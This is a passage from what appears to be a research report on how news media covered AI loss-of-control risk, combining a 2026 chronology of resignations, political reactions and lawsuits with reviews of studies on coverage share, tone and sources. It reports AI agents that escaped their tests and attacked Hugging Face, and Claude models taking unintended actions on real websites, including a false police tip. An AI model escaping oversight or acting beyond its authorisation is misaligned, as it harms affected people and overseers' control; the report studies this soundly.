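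The interview was fairly careful. Bennett said that nobody was describing a chatbot that was out to kill people. Ramkumar explained the worry that models might learn to improve themselves, become hard to predict, learn to reject human commands and eventually gain control of machines such as drones. He added that the people who feared this did not necessarily think it was likely. They also discussed the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors or shape regulation. Coxon's resignation made that suspicion less plausible in his case, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before he would have received his shares in the company.

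Other reports were shorter and more definite. ABC's summary of the Good Morning America segment *Insiders' new AI warning* (2026) said AI could be out of control by late 2027. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) said the warnings were vague and impossible to validate, and that nobody was describing an immediate threat. But these caveats appeared below the headline and the researchers' most alarming quotations.

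Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

### The evening news and the president

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in that attack might be able to take over the whole internet. Altman agreed in a post that weekend, and Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both of theirs, also supported a slowdown.

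The clearest sign of the theme's prominence came the next Monday. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) called AI the "consensus top story" of the evening newscasts on the three traditional US networks. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a site run by the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the press. He accused ABC and NBC of spreading hysteria but thought CBS had let viewers decide for themselves.

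Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), an opinion column with a similar complaint, quoted some of the broadcasts. That morning Savannah Guthrie had opened NBC's "Today" programme with "Doomsday warning!" and a report that leading developers thought humanity was at risk. Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic, said people should be "extremely worried" and described the Hugging Face attack. Guthrie then raised the possibility of "apocalyptic outcomes". On ABC's "World News Tonight", David Muir began with President Trump's rejection of the warnings and the agreement among three rival AI companies that it was time to slow down.

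Both columns were written to criticise the networks, so their quotations may favour the most dramatic lines. They are good evidence that the broadcasts took place but weaker evidence of their overall balance. The quoted passages do show how an incident could be used to support a much larger claim. The attack on Hugging Face was a reason to take escaped agents seriously, but it did not by itself establish that extinction was likely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) separated incidents from the larger claim more clearly. It said that, according to the International AI Safety Report, existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and then described recent incidents that resembled what some experts feared.

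People also credited the 10% figure to different sources as it spread. Muir, as quoted in the Fox column, attributed it to a former AI researcher, and on PBS, Bennett had seemed to attribute it to Coxon. The statement the newspapers had reported came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic.

Trump posted about AI six times that Monday. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. He also believed a slowdown would help China. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), he later phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and assured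 the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

Trump's dismissal of AI risks gave newsrooms another reason to lead with the subject. It had a much greater effect than AI researchers' rebuttals of Hawking and Musk in 2015 because it turned a disagreement among technologists into a White House story. It also came two months before the midterm elections. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasted his posts with Amodei's and Altman's statements and noted that stocks had slipped at the prospect of slower AI expansion.

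Outlets soon divided along political lines. Decoding Fox News (2026), a newsletter hostile to the channel, reviewed 20 hours of its programmes from the week ending 20 September and reported in *Fox News* that the channel had defended the AI industry. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in the Irish Times, Linehan (2026) complained that coverage of the debate had left people without enough answers. Coverage continued to the end of the month, when a White House summit on AI ended without new regulation. In *We Are DOOMED*, another NewsBusters column, Houck (2026) attacked ABC and CBS for criticising that outcome.

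### October to December 2026

The autumn's news came largely from the consequences of the summer's incidents and from further admissions. On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune described a case from July in which a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The failure was minor compared with the breach of Hugging Face, a site that stores code, but a false lead in a murder case is much easier to picture.

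In November the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A group of non-profit organisations had sued five AI companies four days earlier to stop them from developing more advanced models. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped their tests.

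The companies also made news by slowing down slightly. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

Some of the most alarming reports of these months were about misuse. Newsweek, for example, covered an FBI warning on 5 December about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. People were directing those attacks, so the stories were not about loss of control, although readers might easily have connected them with the agents that attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

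### How much coverage was there?

No count of articles or broadcast minutes about loss of control in 2026 was found, so mid-September is described as the peak because of the stories' prominence, such as their place at the top of the evening news. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that public attention to AI risk had surged after Coxon's post. That agrees with the other evidence, but the organisation campaigns on the subject and has an interest in showing that people are paying attention.

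The most widely repeated figures were views on X, which Lichtenberg used to compare Coxon's post with earlier resignations.

| Resignation | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 100 million within days |

By this measure, Coxon's warning was at least 16 times as prominent as Leike's. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts how often a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views. Views are also a poor guide to news coverage. Coxon's post had roughly 100 times as many views as Sharma's, but ABC's online clip about Sharma's resignation lasts almost four minutes, while its clip from the morning after Coxon's resignation lasts a minute and a half.

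A better count is possible. The GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* describes a trial in which software searched the on-screen text of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC (now MS NOW) for chosen keywords and counted the seconds they appeared on screen each day. The trial covered broadcasts from January 2025 to 10 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure. If researchers extended it to December, they could compare the September peak with earlier months. They would still need keywords that separate escaped agents from criminals who use AI, and on-screen captions are often too short to show the difference.

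Databases of AI incidents cannot fill the gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) used it to track how press attention shifted among 14 themes, but the study came out in February, before the surge. The monitor also separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which might. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classified Coxon's warning as a hazard, so a count of incidents alone would omit one of the year's biggest stories.

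### What had changed since 2023?

The arguments changed less than the events that reporters could cite. Coxon's warning closely resembled Hinton's and Leike's, and the heads of the leading companies had already signed a statement about extinction in 2023. But reporters explaining in 2023 how people might lose control of AI had to describe a hypothetical future system, while in 2026 they could start with the Hugging Face incident, a real event with a victim and a company that admitted responsibility.

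Incidents also keep a subject in the news for longer than open letters, which usually produce a day or two of reports and then a round of replies. The Hugging Face attack led to METR's investigation in August, was one of the reasons Amodei gave in September for a slowdown, and became the basis of a lawsuit in November. Each time, journalists had a reason to describe the attack again.

Company leaders had changed what they were asking for. When the Future of Life Institute proposed a pause in 2023, Altman objected that its letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In 2026 he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies justified recklessness. The companies' behaviour did not entirely match what their leaders said. Nolan reported that on the day of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI told journalists it had recently begun training a model significantly more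 powerful than any it had released. The contrast was newsworthy in itself, because it raised questions about both the company's call for a slowdown and its decision to train a more powerful model.

Lichtenberg offers another explanation, which depends more on the audience than on the message. In 2023 AI mainly astonished people, and few objected to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run it. By the summer of 2026 data centres had become unpopular enough for a Republican governor in Texas and a Democratic one in Pennsylvania to restrict them. People who already resented the industry over their electricity bills may have been more willing to listen to a warning about extinction, and politicians had more to gain by repeating it.

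This would help explain why Sharma's post in February attracted so much less attention than Coxon's in September, but so would the incidents, which also happened between the two posts. Luck may have contributed too. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and can start for trivial reasons, such as who happens to share a post first.

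## How large is the theme beside other AI risks, and where is it largest?

Between 2022 and 2024, journalists covering AI wrote far more often about lost jobs, fraud and political manipulation than about loss of control. The best available counts suggest that only a few percent of articles on AI were about people losing control of it or about human extinction. These counts predate the incidents of summer 2026.

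### Seven kinds of risk in six countries

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos made the most detailed comparison of AI risks in the press. They searched the GDELT news database for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Their 40 search terms included "driverless car" and "predictive policing" as well as "artificial intelligence", so an article could qualify without mentioning AI by name. After removing sites that distribute press releases or other outlets' stories, they had 178,172 links, but their software could retrieve the text of only 31,252 (17.5%).

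As in their earlier study, *Global Perspectives*, the researchers used GPT-4o to pick out the relevant articles and summarise each negative effect of AI in a sentence. This produced 36,793 effects from 12,385 articles, about three per article. The researchers checked the summaries for 50 articles by hand and found problems in two. GPT-4o then assigned each effect to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

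| Risk category | Share of US articles reporting harm |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can cover several risks. Economic and environmental harm came first in the United States and South Africa, and misuse came first in the other four countries. System safety, the category that includes most kinds of loss of control, did not come first or second in any of the six.

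These shares include only articles that reported some harm. Across the six countries, 2,366 articles covered system safety, which is 19% of the articles reporting harm but less than 8% of all the articles the researchers retrieved.

### Why 20% overstates loss of control

The system safety category covers much more than loss of control. Besides AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, it includes AI that works unreliably when conditions change, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the question of whether AI deserves rights. The 20% could therefore include articles about whether Google's LaMDA had feelings or about a driverless car that stalled in the rain.

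But some kinds of loss of control fall outside the category. The repository places "loss of human agency and autonomy", which resembles gradual dependence, under human-computer interaction. That category reached only 9.2% in US outlets, and it also includes people who become too attached to chatbots. Companies racing to release unsafe systems count as a socioeconomic risk. Allaham and colleagues published totals only for the seven broad categories, so nobody can calculate loss of control's share from them.

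The problem seems to be the breadth of the category rather than careless sorting. On 300 effects that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o had an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.90, and a perfect 1.00 for system safety. But with seven categories, the test had only about 40 examples of each on average.

The true figure for system safety could also be higher or lower than 20% because some articles are missing from the results, many of them behind paywalls. The results include articles from the New York Times and the Washington Post, but only those that the software could open.

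*Global Perspectives*, by Allaham and colleagues, uses a narrower measure, a category for existential risk that covers human extinction, AI that works against human interests, and loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles that reported harm, which came from 27 countries. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and election interference, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Of the six published categories, only environmental harm, at 1.9%, appeared less often than existential risk.

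This is about 1,180 articles on existential risk, or 2.8% of the 42,853 the researchers could retrieve. The 2.8% matches the theme more closely than the 20% does, but it leaves out minor incidents that threaten nobody's survival.

It also relies on weaker labelling. GPT-4o's average F1 score was only 0.60, so the researchers published results only for the six categories with a recall of at least 0.70. Precision for some of those was in the low to mid 0.60s. If existential risk had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.70, its true share would be about 6.5%, because false positives and false negatives would largely cancel out.

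### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues examined whether the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made coverage more fearful. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before the launch or the six months after. They analysed the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

Their method, frame semantics, uses "frame" differently from media research. Here a frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles in it. The verb "warn", for example, evokes the Warning frame, which has a speaker and a topic. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the speakers are artists and the topic is the use of the images. Software can find such frames in thousands of sentences, but a warning can be about anything, and the artists in this example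 are not worried about losing control of a machine.

The researchers chose 19 frames connected with danger, including Warning, Weapon and Catastrophe. Before the launch, 37.7% of articles contained at least one of them, and afterwards 44.8% did. Coverage of AI also grew from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, slightly more than a sixfold increase, although the study's abstract describes the growth as tenfold. The number of articles with a danger frame therefore rose about seven and a half times. The Warning frame's share of all frames tripled after the launch. It appeared 37 times in the first half of the year and 845 times in the second.

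To identify the dangers, two of the researchers separately read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, half from before the launch and half from after. The table lists some of the kinds of danger they found, with the first reader's count followed by the second's.

| AI as a source of danger | Before (of 200 sentences) | After (of 200 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity, including extinction | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
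| Unspecified or broad dangers | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Lost jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| All sentences in which AI was a danger | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |

Sentences about danger to humanity became more common after the launch, but sentences about other dangers increased faster. Danger to humanity therefore fell from about a third to about a quarter of the sentences that presented AI as a danger. The rise is also uncertain, because chance could easily explain the first reader's increase from 23 to 33, though less easily the second reader's increase from 21 to 35.

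Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, showed a similar pattern. Their number rose from 15 before the launch to 100 after it, but their share of AI coverage stayed at about 1.9%. A regular reader would have come across the idea much more often.

Some of the change in language may come from new outlets entering the data, rather than from ChatGPT changing coverage at the existing ones. Fox News published only about 1% of its articles in the first half of the year, and the five Indian sites also published very little then. The data end on 31 May 2023, a day after the Statement on AI Risk came out, so they include almost none of the reaction to it.

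### Which countries covered it most?

System safety appeared in a larger share of articles reporting harm in Israel and the United States than in India and Australia. Allaham and colleagues found larger differences between the six countries than chance would readily explain.

| Country | Articles reporting harm | System safety | Human-computer interaction | Outlet with most articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
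| United States | 7,983 | 20% | 9% | Forbes (10%) |
| Britain | 2,114 | 19% | 11% | The Guardian (38%) |
| India | 1,255 | 15% | 8% | The Times of India (47%) |
| Australia | 561 | 14% | 9% | The Sydney Morning Herald (40%) |
| Israel | 266 | 21% | 6% | The Jerusalem Post (71%) |
| South Africa | 206 | 18% | 8% | Daily Maverick (72%) |

The gap between the United States and India is probably real for the outlets in the study, because each figure is based on more than a thousand articles. Israel's place at the top is much less certain. With only 266 articles, its underlying share could be from about 17% to 27%. A bigger problem, shown in the last column, is that the Israeli figure comes largely from the Jerusalem Post and the South African one from the Daily Maverick, so one newspaper's choice of subjects could change either country's rank.

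*Global Perspectives*, by Allaham and colleagues, counts existential risk as a separate category. That category's share of articles reporting harm was largest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9.0%, and smallest in Africa. North America had 6.7%, although most of the companies that people were warning about are American. The researchers did not try to explain the regional differences, which they thought would require expertise in each region.

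The ranking of the main risks varied little between regions. Societal risks came first and legal risks second everywhere. Existential risk came fourth in Europe and fifth in most other regions. The researchers suggest that English-language outlets may resemble each other because they follow the same technology companies and share ideas about what makes a story. That would limit how much their coverage reveals about local concerns.

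### News in other languages

There is little evidence from outside the English-language press, and none of it measures the share of coverage about loss of control. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, so fears of catastrophe also appeared outside the English-language press. All three also presented AI's effects as unavoidable, although its course remained uncertain. This differs from loss of control, because a technology can seem unstoppable when companies and governments keep promoting it, even if each system does exactly what its operators want.

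Kimon Kieslich and two other researchers titled their 2022 report on German coverage *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*. The title suggests that stories about robot uprisings were rare in Germany, at least before ChatGPT.

Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared news about AI in 12 countries, including some in the Global South. Their study is broader than most, but it examined frames, tone and trends in AI coverage as a whole. Allaham and colleagues cite it as an example of research that maps the general discussion of AI without concentrating on risks. The study is therefore more useful for comparing countries' attitudes to AI than for comparing how often they discuss losing control of it.

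Research on China often uses English-language newspapers. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) compared how the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, portrayed American and Chinese rivalry over AI. The newspaper collection that Anthis and colleagues used includes China Daily, which the Chinese state owns. Such papers are aimed largely at foreigners and international business readers, so they are a poor guide to what most people in China read. No count of the theme in Chinese-language news was found.

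### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues grouped 69 US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Within the system safety category, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might "annihilate" humankind or cause a loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on unreliable products, such as ChatGPT, whose crude safeguards people could easily break.

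This contrast rests on examples that the researchers quoted, not on a count of articles. One of the right-leaning examples closely resembles the wording of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, so the outlet may have been reporting the letter rather than expressing its own view. The right-leaning group also has only about 460 articles, and more than half of them came from two sites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. NewsBusters criticises other media, so it may repeat claims in order to attack them.

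*Global Perspectives* does include a count, and it shows a difference in the same direction. Among articles reporting harm worldwide, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.1% of those from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning outlets. The highest figure for any group was 23.1%, for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but that group was tiny, and three articles out of 13 would give the same percentage.

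An earlier study seems to contradict this. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023) analysed 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones. Software scored each article from 0 to 100, based on its percentage of positive emotional words minus its percentage of negative ones (Virginia Tech, *How certain media talk about AI*). The researchers attributed the political difference to liberal outlets' greater concern that AI would worsen racial, gender and income inequality. Coverage also became more negative after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, which drew attention to racism.

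Both findings can be true, because an outlet can be generally positive about AI and still write about extinction when it discusses harm. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet each publish 100 articles on AI, including 4 about extinction. The left-leaning outlet reports harm in 60 of its articles and the right-leaning one in 40. The left-leaning outlet is more negative overall, but extinction makes up 10% of the right-leaning outlet's articles on harm and less than 7% of the left-leaning outlet's. As a share of all AI articles, extinction is 4% at both. The real gap between 9.1% and 6.8% might also disappear if researchers measured existential risk this way.

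The studies also covered different outlets and periods. Yi and colleagues studied articles from May 2019 to May 2021, before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023. Their liberal group included the New York Times and the Washington Post, which Allaham and colleagues classed as centre-left rather than left. Their conservative group included the Wall Street Journal, a business newspaper whose readers have reasons to welcome new technology. The Journal had little in common with the political commentary sites that made up most of Allaham and colleagues' right-leaning group.

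The meaning of bias had changed too. In Allaham and colleagues' results, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles on harm from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets often complained that AI was biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Anyone who counted the category without reading the articles would treat these as the same concern.

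A 2018 British study by Brennen and colleagues, quoted by Allaham and colleagues, found a different division, with right-leaning outlets emphasising economics and national security and left-leaning ones emphasising discrimination and privacy. When Roe and Perkins examined British headlines in 2023, they found no strong polarisation. The association between right-leaning outlets and fears of extinction therefore seems specific to a particular time and place. It may already have weakened in the United States, where NewsBusters was accusing television networks of hysteria by September 2026 and President Trump was calling the risk of an AI takeover a hoax.

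### Newer studies

Research published in 2026 mostly supports the view that the press paid more attention to present problems than to future ones. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent US dailies, found that coverage emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. This helps explain why loss of control had such a small share of coverage before the summer's incidents gave journalists current effects to report.

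Anthis and colleagues used software to group words that appeared in similar contexts, both in their newspaper collection, which ends in mid-2024, and in 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. In the newspapers, the group they labelled "X-risk Campaigns" (short for existential risk) included "doomsday", "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons". The Twitter group labelled "Existential Risk" included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". The newspaper vocabulary seems to come partly from the campaign against killer robots, which armies would deploy deliberately. A search for "doomsday" would therefore mix coverage of loss of control with coverage of a debate about weapons.

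The OECD's study of 14 themes in reports of AI incidents and hazards found that some took up a growing share of coverage, while others declined or came and went. Its summary names synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, but not loss of control. Cyberattacks are an awkward substitute for it, since the term could cover both criminals who use AI and AI agents that act without instructions.

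According to an undated note on the OECD's monitor, AI incidents seem to be receiving more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This can happen when other AI coverage, such as news about products and investment, grows faster than reports of harm.

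## Is the coverage alarmist, and whose views does it carry?

Up to 2023, news about AI was on average neutral or mildly positive, although British headlines in spring 2023 warned of danger far more often than they promised benefits. Much of the news was about companies and their products, while warnings about loss of control came from both academics and the industry. No study of tone or sources appears to cover the 2026 surge in coverage, when critics accused the press of spreading a doomsday story that suited AI companies.

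### The complaint about killer robots

Many AI researchers think the press covers their field badly. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the coverage "sensationalised crap" in the Guardian. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, rated it about two out of ten. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists and technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative stories and the press's obsession with "killer robots".

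Of these complaints, a study of tone can test only the charge of negativity. Reid, for example, objected that journalists treat AI as a single thing, a mistake they can make in a cheerful article as easily as in a frightening one.

In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) ran Google's sentiment software on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage of AI was negative. The claim is part of what they called the "Terminator Syndrome", the belief that negative coverage, especially pictures from the *Terminator* films, is to blame for public concern about AI. They feared that scientists who believed this would see little point in talking to journalists or the public.

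Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, describe that result more strongly, as mostly positive coverage. The outlets they list include the New York Times, the Associated Press, Reuters and CNBC. Their finding agrees with Fast and Horvitz's, that optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones, partly because both studies used the New York Times.

### Other studies of tone

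*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) examined 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 by the New York Times, the Guardian and the technology publications Wired and Gizmodo. Software scored each article by how closely its words were related to a list of positive and negative terms. Coverage became more critical over time. Gizmodo had the most positive average, at 0.32, followed by Wired at 0.08, the Guardian at −0.02 and the New York Times at −0.15.

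The average score over all the articles is very close to zero, which suggests that the software may have set zero at the middle of this collection. If so, the scores show which outlets were more negative than others, but not whether the coverage as a whole was neutral or negative.

The study's other results are more useful for judging the complaint about killer robots, and they show that robots were a common subject but lethal ones were not. Nguyen and Hekman sorted the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary. The largest, "Robots in Culture", had 691 articles and included stories about novels, television and art. The group on AI weapons had 110, less than 4% of the total.

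More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. Bias was the most common. Loss of control was not on the list, so the study cannot show how much it contributed to the more critical tone.

Xian and colleagues studied a much larger set of 24,827 English-language articles about language models such as ChatGPT, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. Their software classed 66% of the articles as neutral and 28% as positive, which leaves about 6% negative. Articles about business and new products were the most positive. Articles about regulation and security, the topic most likely to include warnings about loss of control, were often neutral to negative.

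About 12% of the corpus comes from two services that distribute companies' press releases, PR Newswire (1,921 items) and Business Wire (1,155). Companies seldom write negatively about their own products. Xian and colleagues suggest that press releases may help explain why local and specialised American outlets, the category that contains both services, were more positive than national ones.

However, this does not account for the result. Even if the software had classed every item from the two services as positive, removing them would leave roughly 18% of the articles positive and 7% negative. The software is a bigger concern, because its makers trained it on Twitter posts. It was right about 74% of the time on a standard test, also of Twitter posts, and it may do better or worse on long news articles.

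Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The monthly count rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

| Theme | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation or information | 173 | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities, such as errors and crime | 77 | 11% |
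| Journalists' experiments with AI | 28 | 4% |
| Humour | 24 | 4% |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% |

Headlines about impending danger were nearly three times as common as those about benefits. They were not confined to the tabloids, as their share was 47% in the Times and 32% in the Guardian.

Roe and Perkins conclude that coverage is often sensationalised, but their category of "impending danger" is broad. One of their examples is a Daily Mail headline, "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", which uses the language of a robot uprising in a story about employment. Another, from the Independent, reported that Elon Musk was launching a chatbot after warning of "annihilation". Only the second concerns the survival of humanity. The 37% therefore measures how often headlines warned of any serious harm from AI, whether or not the warning was exaggerated.

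The period was also unusual because it included the Bing chatbot's declarations of love, the open letter calling for a pause and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. A study of the previous five months would probably have found fewer warnings. But the pattern may not be specific to Britain. *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on why people hold back from using AI, cites a large study of global coverage in which most headlines about AI were neutral, but more were negative than positive.

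### Why a positive average can hide alarming stories

A newspaper can publish frightening stories about AI every week and still have a positive average sentiment score, because most of its AI coverage is about other things. Xian and colleagues scored positive articles as 1, neutral ones as 0 and negative ones as −1. In the proportions they found, 100 articles would include six negative ones and average 0.22. All six could be about human extinction without changing that average, and six more articles about extinction would lower it only to about 0.15.

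An article can also mention danger briefly while being mainly about something else. Ryazanov and colleagues found language connected with danger in 44.8% of articles from the six months after ChatGPT's launch. But of the types of situation their software identified in sentences about AI, only 2.19% were connected with danger.

Headlines make the contrast greater. Editors write them to attract attention and may choose the most alarming sentence of an otherwise calm article, so someone who reads only headlines may get a much darker impression than someone who reads the articles. An average also gives the top story on the evening news the same weight as a product review that hardly anyone read.

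Finally, sentiment software measures the tone of an article's wording, not whether its claims are true. It might score a calm but baseless prediction as neutral and a sound report of a dangerous fault as negative. The studies are good evidence that coverage up to 2023 was not relentlessly negative, but they cannot show whether a particular story about loss of control was exaggerated.

Vagueness may be a fairer criticism of the coverage than negativity. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, references to risky situations grew more than references to someone or something being at risk. Articles increasingly mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what these were. Such phrases make it hard for readers to tell whether an expert is worried about fraud or extinction.

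### Who gets quoted

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of AI coverage by six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. It concluded that the coverage often repeated companies' self-interested claims about the value of AI and treated the technology mainly as a private commercial matter, which left little room for governments to act.

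In a related analysis, quoted by Nielsen, the same team found that British coverage tended to present AI as a collection of technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". This too is exaggeration, though critics of killer-robot stories seldom mention it. According to Roe and Perkins, the 2018 research also criticised the British press for sensational stories about threats to the world's existence. The two findings are compatible, because a reporter who believes AI can do almost anything has reason to be both excited and afraid.

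Costs may be part of the explanation. Newspapers employ fewer specialist reporters than they once did, and a press release provides a finished story about a subject that is hard to check. A small number of writers also produce much of the coverage. Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 authors in their corpus, but one, Cade Metz, had written close to 200 articles for Wired and the New York Times. Specialists like Metz can question technical claims that a general reporter might accept, but their choice of sources strongly influences what the public reads.

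Research elsewhere has found similar patterns. A Canadian team reported that technology news tended to be optimistic and that established outlets quoted very few critics. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies from various countries, most of which found that coverage assessed AI positively and emphasised economics. A study of four American and British newspapers, summarised by Xian and colleagues, noted that ordinary citizens' views were missing. The University of Manchester describes three leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil as a partial exception because they were more critical and nuanced than earlier research had suggested.

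Industry's share of all sources does not show who spreads warnings about loss of control, because most of those sources were talking about products. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) offer better evidence in *Setting the AI Agenda*, though only for Swedish opinion pieces. They searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three researchers read these 74 and recorded whether the main argument concerned a long-term risk, a short-term risk or neither. Long-term risks included human extinction and other hypothetical dangers.

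Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Only 11 articles were mainly about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of those, people from companies wrote one, and the two groups wrote the other two together. Politicians and campaign groups wrote none. In Sweden, then, companies were not the main source of these warnings.

The academics who gave the warnings, however, worked in fields such as mathematics, economics and philosophy, not computer science, and one mathematician was behind four of the articles. The computer scientists wrote mostly about short-term risks. One of them, Moa Johansson, is also an author of the study and had co-written an article whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Other members of the team classified that article to avoid a conflict of interest.

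With only 11 articles on long-term risk, one prolific author can change the results. Opinion pages also differ from news reports because academics can submit articles to them without waiting for a reporter to contact them. A Swedish news story on the same subject might well have quoted Musk.

### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Critics have suspected for years that frightening stories about AI help the companies that make it. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) described a "strange synergy" between people who hype AI's abilities and people who spread fears about them. It criticized a TIME cover story about machines that might improve themselves and wipe out humanity. A warning that a product could overpower humanity also implies that the product is, or soon will be, extraordinarily capable, which may appeal to investors.

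A second possible motive is to limit competition through regulation. A large company can afford licences and safety tests that would ruin a small competitor, so it may welcome rules that require them. News organisations have their own motive, because alarming stories attract the readers and viewers that advertisers pay to reach.

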